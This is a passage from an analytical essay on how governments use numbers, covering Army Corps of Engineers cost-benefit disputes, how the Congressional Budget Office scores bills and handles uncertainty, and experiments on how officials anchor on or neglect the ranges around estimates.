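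The method also affected which options people discussed. An earlier partnership of local governments had recommended wetlands, replanted riverbanks and the reintroduction of beavers. These options largely dropped out of the debate because analysts assessed projects one at a time. A single wetland is likely to fail such a test, even if many small measures together could do as much as a dam for less money.

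Porter's argument explains well why people here wanted a number. The basin had 11 local governments, the tribes, a public utility, activists and the state, but no single body whose word all of them would accept. His argument explains less well why the number failed to protect anyone. The basin seems to have lacked an agreed method, applied by someone both sides had accepted in advance. The Corps had a fixed threshold, but supporters of a dam could commission a different study with different assumptions, much as the two agencies on the Kings River had each used their own.

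The Cato Institute's article goes further and says that the analysis contributed to the gridlock, which is harder to establish. The dispute is older than the ratios, and people whose farms flood would probably have fought with people who depend on salmon anyway. The writers call the basin typical, but they had worked on it themselves, and one river cannot show how often analysis makes a dispute worse.

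### Objections and replies

Distrust may explain why a law requires a calculation, but the numbers are more than protection, because their values change what officials do. The Corps's low ratios kept it from recommending dams in the Chehalis Basin, and the EPA's estimates helped it to adopt a much stricter limit on lead in gasoline. Both examples are consistent with Porter's argument. He grants that social scientists had good scientific reasons to adopt statistics, and he does not call quantification false.

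That reply makes the thesis hard to refute with examples of useful analysis. A better test is what agencies do when the pressure stops. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gave up benefit-cost analysis when Congress relaxed the requirement, as Porter would expect. An agency that kept using a rigid method for decades after everyone had stopped asking for it would be evidence against his thesis.

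Another objection is that even fixed rules leave people dependent on whoever applies them. Porter largely agrees, saying that rules never enforce themselves and that it usually takes other experts to determine when someone has broken them. Ravetz notes that when the railroads opposed waterways, the two sides came to argue more about the quality of the expert witnesses than about the details of the calculations.

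Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, obtained an affidavit and other documents about the Army Corps of Engineers' seven-year, $50 million study of larger locks on the upper Mississippi. It alleges that senior Corps officials were determined to tell Congress that the project was justified, whatever their own economists and engineers thought. Downsizing Government's *Cutting the Army Corps of Engineers*, which argues for a smaller agency, says the Corps has a history of distorting its analyses. OPB's *9 times the US Army Corps of Engineers miscalculated badly* lists projects that cost more or delivered less than the agency had projected. Critics chose these examples, so they don't show how often the Corps is wrong, but they suggest that decades of detailed rules have not persuaded everyone to trust its figures.

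*Evaluations of Flood Risk Management Projects Could Benefit from Increased Transparency* (2019), a more neutral review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, is less critical. It examined eight Army Corps of Engineers flood studies and found the economics generally consistent with best practice, but most of the analyses did not discuss what important limitations in their models and data meant for the results. The rules also left the Corps some choice, and in one case it recommended a levee three feet higher than the option with the greatest net benefits because the local sponsor had asked for it. GAO warns that the eight studies do not represent all of the Corps's work.

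More elaborate rules may not help. In another oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a man who had worked for both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation said that the analysis had become more sophisticated, which "makes it appear like we are getting better answers". He was unsure whether the answers were better.

Opponents who cannot find errors in the arithmetic can also attack the rules behind it. A study released by the National Waterways Foundation, and reported in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, criticizes the Corps for counting savings in transport costs but ignoring other benefits of navigation projects. Environmental Defense made the opposite complaint about the Mississippi locks, saying that officials were trying to make a project look better than it was. People have more reason to argue about methods when money is short. The Congressional Research Service's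 *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* says that Congress faces demand for more projects than the Corps can deliver, and that stakeholders' concerns draw attention to how the Corps evaluates projects. A government can also discard a number along with the method used to produce it, as the Trump administration did with the federal social cost of carbon.

The best defense of fixed methods is that they make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge. Porter, interviewed by Florin in *The Greatest Number*, asks what would happen if a few officials decided who receives welfare by their own sense of need. They might well favor people close to them, and applicants who seemed different would suffer most, even without any ill will. Rules protect these applicants by denying everyone special treatment. Porter also sees a loss, because he says many experts would have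 given subtler analyses if skeptical outsiders had not been watching.

This defence holds even if the rules do not produce agreement. In the Chehalis Basin, critics could find the $300 million credit because it had to appear in the study. They could then ask whether the state would have raised the highway without a dam. That is a much better question than whether the flood authority is honest, because someone can look for evidence on it. The same applies when a government wants to deregulate. Goodwin (2017) argued that President Trump's plans to repeal regulations would run into the required cost-benefit tests. He also expected the administration to manipulate the figures, but officials who do that leave a calculation that their opponents can challenge in court.

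Numbers can replace trust only if someone can check the calculation and present the result to someone who can act on it. A company that opposes a rule can hire economists and lawyers to do this. It was harder for residents of the Chehalis Basin, because the Army Corps of Engineers' 2012 report on levees there ran to 960 pages with no executive summary, and people who wanted to test a different assumption could not rerun the analyses.

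## The Congressional Budget Office as official scorekeeper

Members of Congress are poorly placed to rerun a long analysis themselves, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does the calculations for them. Its scores are estimates of how bills would change federal spending and revenue. Unlike a regulatory impact analysis, a score leaves out a policy's costs and benefits to the rest of society.

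CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* reports that the agency usually produces 600 to 800 cost estimates a year, plus about 400 for mostly uncontroversial bills that the House handles under a faster procedure. Its analysts also answer thousands of requests for help, many from committees that are still drafting legislation. They keep the preliminary estimates they provide confidential until the proposal becomes public.

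### How CBO makes a score

CBO starts from a baseline, a ten-year projection of spending and revenue that generally assumes current laws will stay in place. CBO does not intend the baseline as a prediction, since Congress is bound to change some of those laws. A bill's score is the difference between the baseline and the spending and revenue CBO expects if the bill passes.

Suppose a program pays $1,000 a year to each of 10 million people, so the baseline includes $100bn for it over ten years. A bill would raise the payment to $1,200. If nobody changed their behavior, the bill would cost $20bn over the same period. But CBO also estimates how people would respond. If CBO expected another 500,000 eligible people to claim the larger payment, it would project the program to cost $12.6bn a year instead of $10bn, for a score of $26bn. If the increase began in the sixth year, the score would be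 $13bn, although the annual cost would be the same once it took effect.

For tax bills, CBO uses estimates from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a nonpartisan committee of both chambers. The choice of baseline matters a great deal when a tax cut has an end date. If a cut worth $10bn a year expires after four years, the baseline includes the higher revenue from year five onward. A bill that makes the cut permanent would therefore cost $60bn over the ten-year budget window, even though taxpayers would keep paying what they pay now.

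CBO's scores account for how the people affected by a bill will respond, but they usually leave out changes in the size of the whole economy because CBO considers most bills' effect on it negligible. Conventional scores also omit the interest on any extra debt. These omissions can matter a lot for a large bill, though they rarely matter for a small one.

### Why Congress wants one number

Each year's budget resolution, when Congress passes one, sets levels for spending and revenue. A member can object to a bill that breaches those levels, and the Senate often needs 60 of its 100 votes to overcome the objection. If the rules allow a committee to add $100bn to spending and its bill is estimated to cost between $80bn and $120bn, nobody can tell from that range whether the bill complies.

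In *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (2021), Philip Joyce gives this as probably the most important reason for point estimates. He adds that if CBO published ranges, supporters of a bill would quote the low end and opponents the high end. Joyce, a professor of public policy, worked at CBO in the early 1990s and later wrote a book about the agency.

CBO's scores are formally advisory, and CBO has no power to block a bill. The House and Senate Budget Committees enforce the budget rules, and they can use CBO's figures to do so but do not have to.

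In a February 2025 primer on uncertainty, CBO (2025) confirms that it gives "a specific amount" and no range. The amount generally reflects the middle of the distribution of the most likely outcomes. Charles Manski, an economist known for criticizing official figures that convey too much certainty, commented on an early draft of the primer.

CBO publishes ranges when no budget rule depends on the figure. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that the economy will grow by between 0.5 and 3.9 percent in 2026. For the government shutdown of late 2025, CBO (2026) estimated a permanent loss of between $7bn and $14bn, depending on how long the shutdown lasted. CBO can clearly present uncertainty, so the single figure in a score has more to do with what Congress needs it for.

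Some politicians can accept a very wide range. In a question reproduced in CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites CBO's estimate that a constellation of space-based missile interceptors could cost between $161bn and $831bn. She gave both figures, although she was pressing CBO about rising costs and could have quoted only the higher one. This is weak evidence against Joyce's worry, because it is a single written question and no vote depended on it. Joyce himself would like CBO to show the uncertainty in its scores more systematically.

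### Six sources of uncertainty

The primer lists six common reasons why a score might be wrong. The examples show how much judgment can go into the figure.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | How CBO arrived at a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Broad wording | A 2019 bill ordering a study of the condition of public schools | Assumed officials would inspect a sample of schools, which costs less than extensive site visits |
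| Too little data | A 2019 bill charging royalties on gold, copper and similar minerals from federal land | Pieced together production from other reports, national data and maps of mines |
| People's and states' behavior | A 2012 Supreme Court ruling that let states refuse to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes | Estimated what share of the affected people lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all |
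| The baseline itself | A 2024 bill limiting increases in food benefits | Compared the limit with increases it already expected from reviews in 2027 and 2032 |
| Unclear number of eligible people | A 2019 law on benefits for veterans who served in the seas near Vietnam | Estimated how many were still alive, had a relevant illness, and were newly eligible |
| Dependence on a future event | A 2023 bill paying communities for their response to spills of hazardous materials | Assumed about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each |

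The spills most resemble the rare disasters that risk models cover. CBO's assumptions imply a cost of about $18m a year. It expected most spills to cost less than $230,000 and the worst to cost several times more, so a typical spill would have been a poor guide to the total. The average works reasonably well here because there are dozens of spills a year and the transport department keeps records of them. CBO acknowledges that the timing and frequency of such events are especially hard to predict without historical data.

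In the three-row hazard from the start of this reference, the middle outcome is a loss of $1bn and the expected value is $11.8bn. The primer does not explain how far a score should move toward the expected value in such a case.

### How the office earned its standing

Before Congress created CBO in 1974, the only budget figures came from the executive branch. Joyce notes that the executive branch understandably based them on the assumption that the president's economic policies would work. Congress wanted its own numbers so that it could argue with the White House.

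CBO soon disagreed with presidents of both parties, challenging Jimmy Carter's energy policy and then Ronald Reagan's fiscal projections. Joyce gives much of the credit to Alice Rivlin, the first director, who set up procedures to protect the analyses from politics and insisted on readable reports. Members of Congress criticized her for appearing too much in public, including at press conferences and on television news. She later kept a lower profile, as have most of her successors.

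The office makes no policy recommendations and hires staff without regard to party. Joyce thinks avoiding recommendations protects its reputation, because an office that told Congress which bills to pass would soon look like a participant in the debate. He also credits Budget Committee chairs from both parties with choosing directors responsibly and shielding CBO from political pressure. His history only partly fits Porter's argument. Congress wanted CBO's numbers because it distrusted the White House, but it accepts them largely because it trusts CBO.

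Still, Congress does not always wait for CBO's estimates. Joyce cites CBO's count of 291 formal estimates for bills considered on the House or Senate floor, of which CBO finished 75 percent before the debate. He suspects that the rest were late mainly because Congress was unwilling to wait.

### How accurate the scores are

CBO regularly compares its economic and budget projections with what happened, and it has published a review of its oil-price forecasts. But those comparisons test the forecasts behind its cost estimates more than the estimates themselves. As of 2021, according to Joyce, CBO did not systematically check the accuracy of its cost estimates, because most of the bills it scores never become law and most of the others change existing programs, which makes it hard to tell later how much of the spending came from the change. The exceptions are new programs, such as Medicare's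 prescription drug benefit, where all the spending is new.

Joyce sees little evidence that CBO tends to underestimate costs. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers would also find little evidence of bias if they could check very few of the estimates.

CBO's projections sometimes change a lot within a year. Senator Chuck Grassley asked about its estimate that Medicare's hospital trust fund would run out in 2040, 12 years earlier than its previous estimate. Medicare's trustees expected 2033. CBO traced most of the remaining gap between its estimate and the trustees' to spending per patient, which it expected to grow by 3.5 percent a year between 2024 and 2034, while the trustees expected 5.1 percent. CBO's rate was close to the 3.6 percent a year of 2020 to 2024, while the trustees' rate was above even the 4.5 percent of the 2000s. But growth was only 0.6 percent a year in the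 2010s, so past growth is an unreliable guide for either forecast.

A small revision to CBO's deficit projections can conceal large changes that partly offset each other. In February 2026, CBO (2026) raised its projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $1.4tn, or 6 percent, from its January 2025 projections. New tax and spending law added $4.7tn, immigration enforcement and related actions added $0.5tn, and higher tariffs subtracted $3.0tn. These changes were not forecasting errors in the usual sense, because the baseline is not meant to anticipate new policy. Comparing the old baseline with actual deficits would therefore be an unfair test of CBO's skill.

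### The 2010 health reform

The Affordable Care Act is Joyce's best example of a score that influenced a law. President Barack Obama had promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit. Drafters therefore needed a bill that their colleagues would support and that CBO would score as not adding to the deficit. They wrote many provisions the way they did because they knew how CBO would score them.

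In December 2008, CBO explained in advance how it would treat the main elements of a health reform, such as limits on insurance premiums, and published a separate volume of options with their costs. Members of Congress could then draft bills with these rules in mind, and CBO could apply the same assumptions to competing bills.

In its final score of the Affordable Care Act, in March 2010, CBO estimated that the act would reduce deficits by roughly $140bn over ten years, and gave no range. CBO assumed that every state would expand Medicaid, as the act required. Two years later the Supreme Court made expansion optional, and CBO had to estimate what different groups of states might do. A range based only on uncertainty about costs and enrollment would not have included the possibility that expansion would become optional.

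This is clear instrumental use, since the law would have been different without the score. The score had this influence because the president had made his signature depend on it. The changes did not necessarily all improve the law. Drafters can lower a score by finding real savings, but also by delaying a benefit so that more of its cost falls outside the ten-year window. Joyce warns more generally that focusing on the federal cost can lead Congress to redesign policies in shortsighted ways.

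Much of this kind of influence leaves no public record. If a committee drops an expensive provision after a confidential estimate, the published score covers only the cheaper bill. Researchers who compare published scores with votes would miss the dropped provision, just as studies of politicians' choices among road projects miss those that planners reject beforehand.

### The 2025 reconciliation act

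In June 2025 CBO estimated that the House version of President Trump's main tax and spending bill would add $2.4tn to deficits over ten years. The bill's supporters attacked the score, Congress passed an amended version, and it became law on July 4. As a reconciliation bill, it could pass the Senate by a simple majority if it stayed within certain budget limits.

Part of the dispute was about the baseline. The 2017 tax cuts were about to expire, so extending them would cost a great deal measured against current law, like the $10bn tax cut in the example above. Senate Republicans chose to measure the bill against current policy, which made the extension look free. CBO could publish the figure it considered right, but the Senate decided which baseline to use when applying its own rules.

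Supporters also complained that the score left out the bill's effect on economic growth. This is a fair criticism of a conventional score for such a large bill, and CBO later estimated that effect. *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act* (CBO, 2026) describes how the agency modeled the act's effects on demand in the short term and on the supply of labor and capital in the longer term.

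The short-term part of that model shows how uncertain growth is. CBO first estimates how much more people would spend, assuming that households that cannot borrow or save spend all of a rise in their income in the year they receive it, while other households spend 2 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income. It then multiplies the added demand by a factor that accounts for further effects on the economy. In CBO's central estimate, $100 of added demand raises output by a total of $115 over the first four quarters. The low and high estimates are $38 and $190, a fivefold difference. Over eight quarters, the central estimate falls to $50, partly because the Federal Reserve would respond to the stronger economy.

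CBO found that the act would make the economy larger, as its supporters had argued, but would also raise interest rates and add to the debt on which the government pays interest. The $4.7tn estimate in the February 2026 outlook includes the economic effects and the interest. It covers the final law and a ten-year period that starts a year later, so it is not directly comparable with the June figure. Still, it does not support the idea that growth would pay for the act.

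Someone who thinks CBO is politically biased may not accept this reply, since CBO also made the second estimate. A better test is whether its findings always hurt the same side. In the same outlook, CBO credits Trump's tariffs with reducing deficits by $3.0tn, a figure that strongly favors the administration. CBO had estimated that foreign exporters absorbed only about 5 percent of the tariffs' cost, contrary to the president's claims. But when Warren asked about this, CBO volunteered newer evidence that the share might have reached 10 to 15 percent by late 2025, which is slightly better for the president. These examples do not rule out bias, but they make deliberate bias harder to believe.

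The act passed despite its score. According to Joyce, CBO has the most influence over fiscal policy when Congress wants to reduce deficits, as it did in the 1990s. In 2010 the president had made deficit neutrality a condition, but in 2025 the majority was willing to borrow, or at least to use a baseline that hid the borrowing. Critics still quoted CBO's figures against the act. Drafters may also have trimmed some provisions because of the score, though this can't be determined from the published figures.

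### Artificial intelligence in CBO's projections

CBO's first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, came out in December 2024. Its abstract describes even the direction of the effects on federal revenue and spending as uncertain. The House Budget Committee (2024), which had commissioned the report, promoted it as offering "critical insights" into AI's economic benefits and challenges, and noted that the analysis was qualitative.

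In 2025 CBO projected that federal debt would rise from 100 percent of GDP to 156 percent by 2055. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* examined eight alternatives, six with different economic conditions and two with different budget policies. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), a column from the Financial Times, reports that debt would be 113 percent of GDP in the scenario where annual productivity growth was 0.5 percentage points higher. The investment firm Apollo suggested that AI could solve the American fiscal problem, and the columnist thought the White House economic team shared that optimism.

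But CBO did not predict this outcome. The scenario shows what would happen to the debt if productivity grew faster, and the column concedes that CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI alone. In another scenario, debt exceeds 200 percent of GDP because interest rates rise faster than expected. Anyone who picks the scenario they like best is using CBO's reputation to support a forecast CBO did not make.

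CBO's own central assumption was much smaller. Its 2026 outlook assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, or about 1 percent in total. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* compares the resulting economic growth of 1.8 percent a year with the administration's expectation of 3.0 percent. In a wire report, Lawder and Cowan wrote that the small AI effect undercut one of the administration's main arguments for lower interest rates.

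That assumption may already be too low. CBO completed the forecast on December 3, 2025, according to its January summary, CBO (2026), so it could not account for AI developments in 2026. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO when it scored the health reform, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost, but cautioned that "I don't think anybody can know" the real number.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examined four scenarios built on CBO's projections in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (July 2026). They didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they thought it would be exceedingly difficult. Their measure is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined.

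In the first scenario, productivity grows by 1.6 percent a year in most of the private sector, instead of the 1.1 percent that CBO projects, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, the economy is about 16 percent larger, and debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's baseline, where it reaches 175 percent of GDP. Thirty of those 39 points come from the assumption that spending on many programs would grow more slowly than the economy. Congress has not usually let that happen for long. If it kept spending fully in line with GDP, debt would be only about 9 points lower.

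In the second scenario, all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of the population. Debt is lower still, by 49 percent of GDP, mainly because richer people pay higher tax rates. In the third, about 3 million people at any given time are also out of work or have left the labor force because of AI. The researchers assume that other workers make up the lost output, so they expect roughly the same debt as in the second scenario and do not estimate it separately. In the fourth, productivity grows one percentage point faster than CBO projects, there are 6 percent fewer workers, and all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital.

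An official who looked only at the debt would prefer the second scenario to the first and could not tell the second from the third. Dynan and colleagues recognize this and spend much of the paper on inequality and job loss. They do not examine AI regulation or AI's effects on national security, so their scenarios cannot be used to estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe or the value of preventing one.

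### What a score leaves out

A CBO score measures a policy's effect on the federal budget and leaves out most of its other benefits and harms. CBO sometimes reports other effects, such as how many people a health bill would insure, but those do not count toward the budget limits. Joyce points out that a policy that helps people live longer may have a worse score because those people spend more years on government health programs.

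The same problem would arise for a law against the three-row hazard. Suppose the government paid the $3bn a year to prevent the catastrophic years, and that it would otherwise pay a fifth of the $1,000bn loss in each of them. The expected federal saving is about $2bn a year, so even if CBO counted all of it, the law would add about $1bn a year to the deficit. Congress would see a score of $10bn in added deficits over ten years, even though the country as a whole would gain about $7bn a year after costs.

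The costs of an AI safety bill would be easier to see than its benefits. For example, a bill might create a federal inspection office for $50m a year and require AI developers to pay for outside audits. CBO would estimate that the office would cost $500m over ten years. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, it would also have to identify the audits as a mandate on the private sector if they cost more than a threshold ($164m in 2019). But CBO would not have to estimate the harm that the audits might prevent.

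Joyce does not think CBO should fill this gap with full cost-benefit analyses. They would require many more staff, benefits are even harder to value than costs, and the results would come close to recommendations. He would rather Congress treat the score as one input and consider the wider effects itself. This is sensible, but the rules give members a reason to ignore it, because they allow challenges to a bill for exceeding a budget limit but not for failing to prevent a disaster.

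## How a range becomes one number

CBO gives a single figure for a bill because Congress has budget limits to enforce. Most people who use economic models have no such limits to enforce, but the range around an estimate is often left out anyway.

Suppose researchers tell a labor minister that a job-training program raises employment among its participants by 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 16. She had expected an effect of about 2. A month later she tells parliament that the program raises employment by 8 points. There are at least four possible reasons she left out the interval, and listeners can't tell from her speech which apply. A remedy for one may not address the others.

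### Why the interval disappears

One possibility is anchoring, the tendency to keep later judgments close to the first number seen, even when that number deserves little weight. If the minister read the figure 8 first, her own estimate may stay close to it even after her economists explain that the true effect is probably smaller.

She may also have given too little weight to the interval's width, a bias called variance neglect. A minister with this bias would be almost as confident in the estimate of 8 if the interval were 0 to 16 as if it were 6 to 10.

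An official may also report a single number because a rule requires it. If the budget form has one box for a program's effect, her department must put one number in it, even if everyone there understands the uncertainty interval. Governments that use a central value for the social cost of carbon similarly need one figure.

Finally, she may have picked the figure that suited her. A supporter of the program can quote 8, or even "up to 16", and an opponent can say the effect may be zero, without either of them misreading the study.

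Charles Manski, the economist who commented on CBO's primer, uses the term "conventional certitude" for a prediction that people generally accept as accurate, though it isn't necessarily so. CBO's scores are one of his main examples. Both sides in a debate argue from the same figure because sharing one is convenient, and eventually few people ask about the range. Even people whose case the number hurts accept it, unlike when people pick a figure that suits their own case. A rule often starts such a convention, and habit can keep it going.

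Only anchoring and variance neglect are mistakes in how people read a range. Better charts or training might correct them, but the budget form would still have space for only one number, and a minister who left out the interval on purpose would still leave it out.

A single speech is consistent with all of these explanations, so telling them apart requires a comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
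|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Give people the same figures in a different order, or start with an irrelevant one | Answers move toward the first figure |
| Variance neglect | Keep the estimate the same and change the width of the interval | Answers change too little |
| A rule | Look at the same office's work where the rule does not apply | The office publishes ranges there |
| Choice by advocates | See what opposing sides quote from the same analysis | Each side quotes the figure that helps it |
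| Conventional certitude | Ask opposing sides which figure they use, then ask them privately how sure they are of it | They use the same figure but privately doubt it |

Researchers can test the first two causes in experiments, where they control what people see. For the others, they mostly have to rely on documents and interviews. For example, CBO publishes ranges for economic growth but single figures for bills, which suggests that the single figures come from a rule. Several causes can also operate together, as when an advocate picks a figure that then anchors everyone who hears it.

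### How far a result should move an estimate

Researchers need a benchmark for how much someone should allow for variance before they can say that the person neglects it. The usual one is Bayesian updating, in which a reader combines an earlier belief with a new result and gives more weight to whichever is more certain.

Suppose the minister's earlier estimate was 2 points with a standard deviation of 2, so she thought the effect probably lay between 0 and 4. The study's estimate is 8, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 16. That interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error, which measures the study's uncertainty, is about 4.

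The weight on the new result is

weight = (variance of the earlier belief) / (variance of the earlier belief + variance of the result),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation or standard error. Here that is 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2. The minister should move a fifth of the way from 2 to 8, which takes her to 3.2. With a standard error of 1, the weight would be 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and she should move to 6.8.

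| Standard error of the result | Approximate 95% interval | Weight on the result | New estimate | Standard deviation of the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 10 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 to 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The two studies have the same headline number, but her estimate should be 6.8 after the precise study and 3.2 after the imprecise one. If she gave each result a weight of one half, she would arrive at 5 both times, which is 1.8 too low in the first case and 1.8 too high in the second. Variance neglect can therefore lead people to give good evidence too little weight as well as to give weak evidence too much.

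The same arithmetic helps define the other mistakes. A number that contains no information should get zero weight, so any movement toward it is anchoring. Someone who is too attached to an earlier belief gives the new result too little weight, whether or not it is precise.

The benchmark assumes bell-shaped distributions, so it is a poor guide to a hazard whose expected value depends on a rare disaster. It also assumes that the standard error covers all the important uncertainty. If the study's method might be wrong, the minister should stop short of 3.2.

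### Officials and confidence intervals

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) used this benchmark to test people who work on development programs. They recruited 400 respondents, mostly at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as program officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

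Respondents first assigned probabilities to a range of effects that a hypothetical program might have on school enrollment. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies. The researchers randomly varied whether these results were better or worse than the respondent had expected, and whether the confidence intervals were narrow, wide or missing. Respondents then stated their beliefs again, so the researchers could calculate how much weight each person had given the new results and compare it with the benchmark.

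The evidence for variance neglect is mixed. It was statistically significant in only one of three regressions. That regression excluded everyone whose weight fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and only 55 percent of the weights fell inside it. Some of the excluded people had moved their estimates past the new results or away from them, perhaps because they found the on-screen sliders hard to use. Vivalt and Coville also separately estimated the size of the bias for each person, and the median was significantly different from zero among policymakers, aid staff and researchers alike.

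Respondents also tended to give more weight to good news than to equally surprising bad news. The researchers simulated how the two biases together would affect a typical respondent who saw six studies of cash transfers. The respondent would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.1 a Bayesian would expect. The respondent would also be much too sure of that estimate, stating a 95 percent interval 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

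The policymakers started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programs. The experiment found no significant difference in bias between the groups, but with only about 80 policymakers in the sample, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Another part of the experiment shows that officials and their advisers do allow for uncertainty, though perhaps too little. Respondents saw real results and divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. On average, they gave 36.4 percent to cash transfers. Widening the intervals from 2 to 5 points on each side of the estimates lowered that share by 8.4 percentage points, while raising the estimates by one point increased it by 7.1 points. Respondents who saw the wider intervals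 also gave more to further research, which seems sensible.

The clearest evidence of variance neglect comes from the public. Vivalt and Coville ran further experiments with 877 paid online workers and asked how many tokens they would give up to see a study's result before making a guess. A Bayesian would have given up about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise, but participants offered 22 and 17. They also offered more for a result with a 99 percent interval than for the same result with a 95 percent interval, although both intervals convey the same information.

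When the researchers described precision by sample size, the offers ranged from 26 tokens to 15. That is closer to the benchmark, though still far from it. An analyst can easily add a sample size to a summary, but this helps less with a rare disaster, for which there may be no sample to report.

### Officials and the size of an effect

The effect of a range on a decision also depends on whether officials respond differently to small and large numbers. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested this with 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies whose jobs involved producing evidence about programs or acting on it. Their most common pay grade was 14 on the 15-grade federal scale. Of those invited, 13 percent took part, so the participants were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues.

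Each employee read descriptions of six hypothetical programs and chose the highest cost at which each would still be worth funding. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, the effect on them and how long it lasted. The product of these three is the program's total impact in person-years, which the researchers randomly varied by factors of up to 1,000.

An elasticity of 1 would mean that employees' valuations of a program rose in proportion to its impact. The researchers estimated 0.33, which implies that employees valued a program with ten times the impact only about twice as highly. In a sample of 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21.

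Toma and Bell also tested two decision aids to help the employees make the comparison. The elasticity rose by 0.26 when employees saw two versions of the same program side by side, and by 0.20 when they had a calculator that converted each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped. The calculator used only information that employees already had, so their original answers were probably not just a matter of preference. Preference may still explain part of them, since an official might reasonably see some fixed value in starting a program, whatever its size.

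With the side-by-side display, employees would value ten times the impact almost four times as much. Some may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice the difference between the two versions, though this is less of a concern with the calculator.

The experiment did not include uncertain estimates, so it did not test variance neglect, but it suggests that officials may treat the two ends of a range as more alike than they are. If a program's estimated benefit is between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years, officials with an elasticity of 0.33 would value the high end at only about twice the low end, and may see little reason to ask which is nearer the truth.

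A single figure can also help. The calculator combined three quantities that officials had trouble combining themselves, and their choices then followed the evidence more closely. A single figure does harm mainly when it hides something that would change the decision, such as a small chance of a very large loss.

### Holding on to an earlier number

The danger in the minister's case was that she would believe a new number too readily, but officials can also believe one too little. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) surveyed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference for *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led delegations.

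The policymakers first gave their probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100. They then saw climate models' forecasts for one emissions path and gave their probabilities again, assuming that path. Nineteen percent adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61 percent moved toward them, but on average the new answers stayed closer to the policymakers' earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. The researchers gave the same task to 140 European business students, who started from similar beliefs and moved further toward the forecasts. These figures predate a correction that the journal published in April 2017.

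Bosetti and colleagues describe this as anchoring on prior beliefs. The anchor was the policymakers' own opinion, so the experiment does not show that they would anchor on a headline number in a report. The experiment also has no exact benchmark like the minister's 3.2, and someone who knows about the disputes over climate models might have good reason to give the models limited weight.

Still, the first answers reflected uncertainty about both future emissions and the climate, while the second question fixed the emissions. People who gave the same probabilities both times answered as if knowing the emissions path made no difference, which is hard to defend unless they had already expected that path.

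Active negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers. The researchers suggest that the negotiators may have been wary of departing from their countries' positions. If so, the apparent anchoring was partly advocacy, even in a survey. Comparing the same negotiators' public and private answers would help to distinguish anchoring from advocacy.

How the forecasts were presented also mattered. Some policymakers saw only the average forecast and the range covering the central 90 percent of the models. Others also saw the models outside that range, or a dot for every model. Those who saw all the dots were more likely to move close to the forecasts, except for warming above 4°C. The business students showed no such effect, so an organization that tests its charts only on students could choose the wrong one for officials.

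Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, studied the more familiar kind of anchoring, in which an outside number influences a judgment. Their sample was 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one task, participants set a maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails, and in the other they rated an employee's performance. The researchers gave some participants a high starting number and others a low one.

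Both tasks repeated experiments from Italy and again found anchoring, though its size differed. Some participants first had to give two reasons why the starting number was inappropriate. This reduced the bias, though an exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit depends on the context. The technique takes little effort, and a department could try it by asking officials to write down two reasons why a model's central estimate might be wrong before they discuss it.

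The experiment used ordinary management tasks, and no participant read an economic model. A model's estimate, unlike an arbitrary starting number, usually deserves some weight, so asking officials to argue against it could make them discount good evidence. It might lead people like the negotiators in Paris, who already gave the forecasts little weight, to give them even less.

### Does showing uncertainty cost trust?

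Analysts and politicians also sometimes give one figure instead of a range because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. They may do this even when they have no preferred number. Most of the evidence on whether this fear is justified comes from studies of the public.

*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, describes how van der Bles and colleagues tested news stories on topics such as global warming and immigration in 2020. Describing the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the statistics and their source, but giving a numerical range did not. A politician who avoids ranges because vague warnings went badly in the past may therefore be wrong to expect the same reaction to a range.

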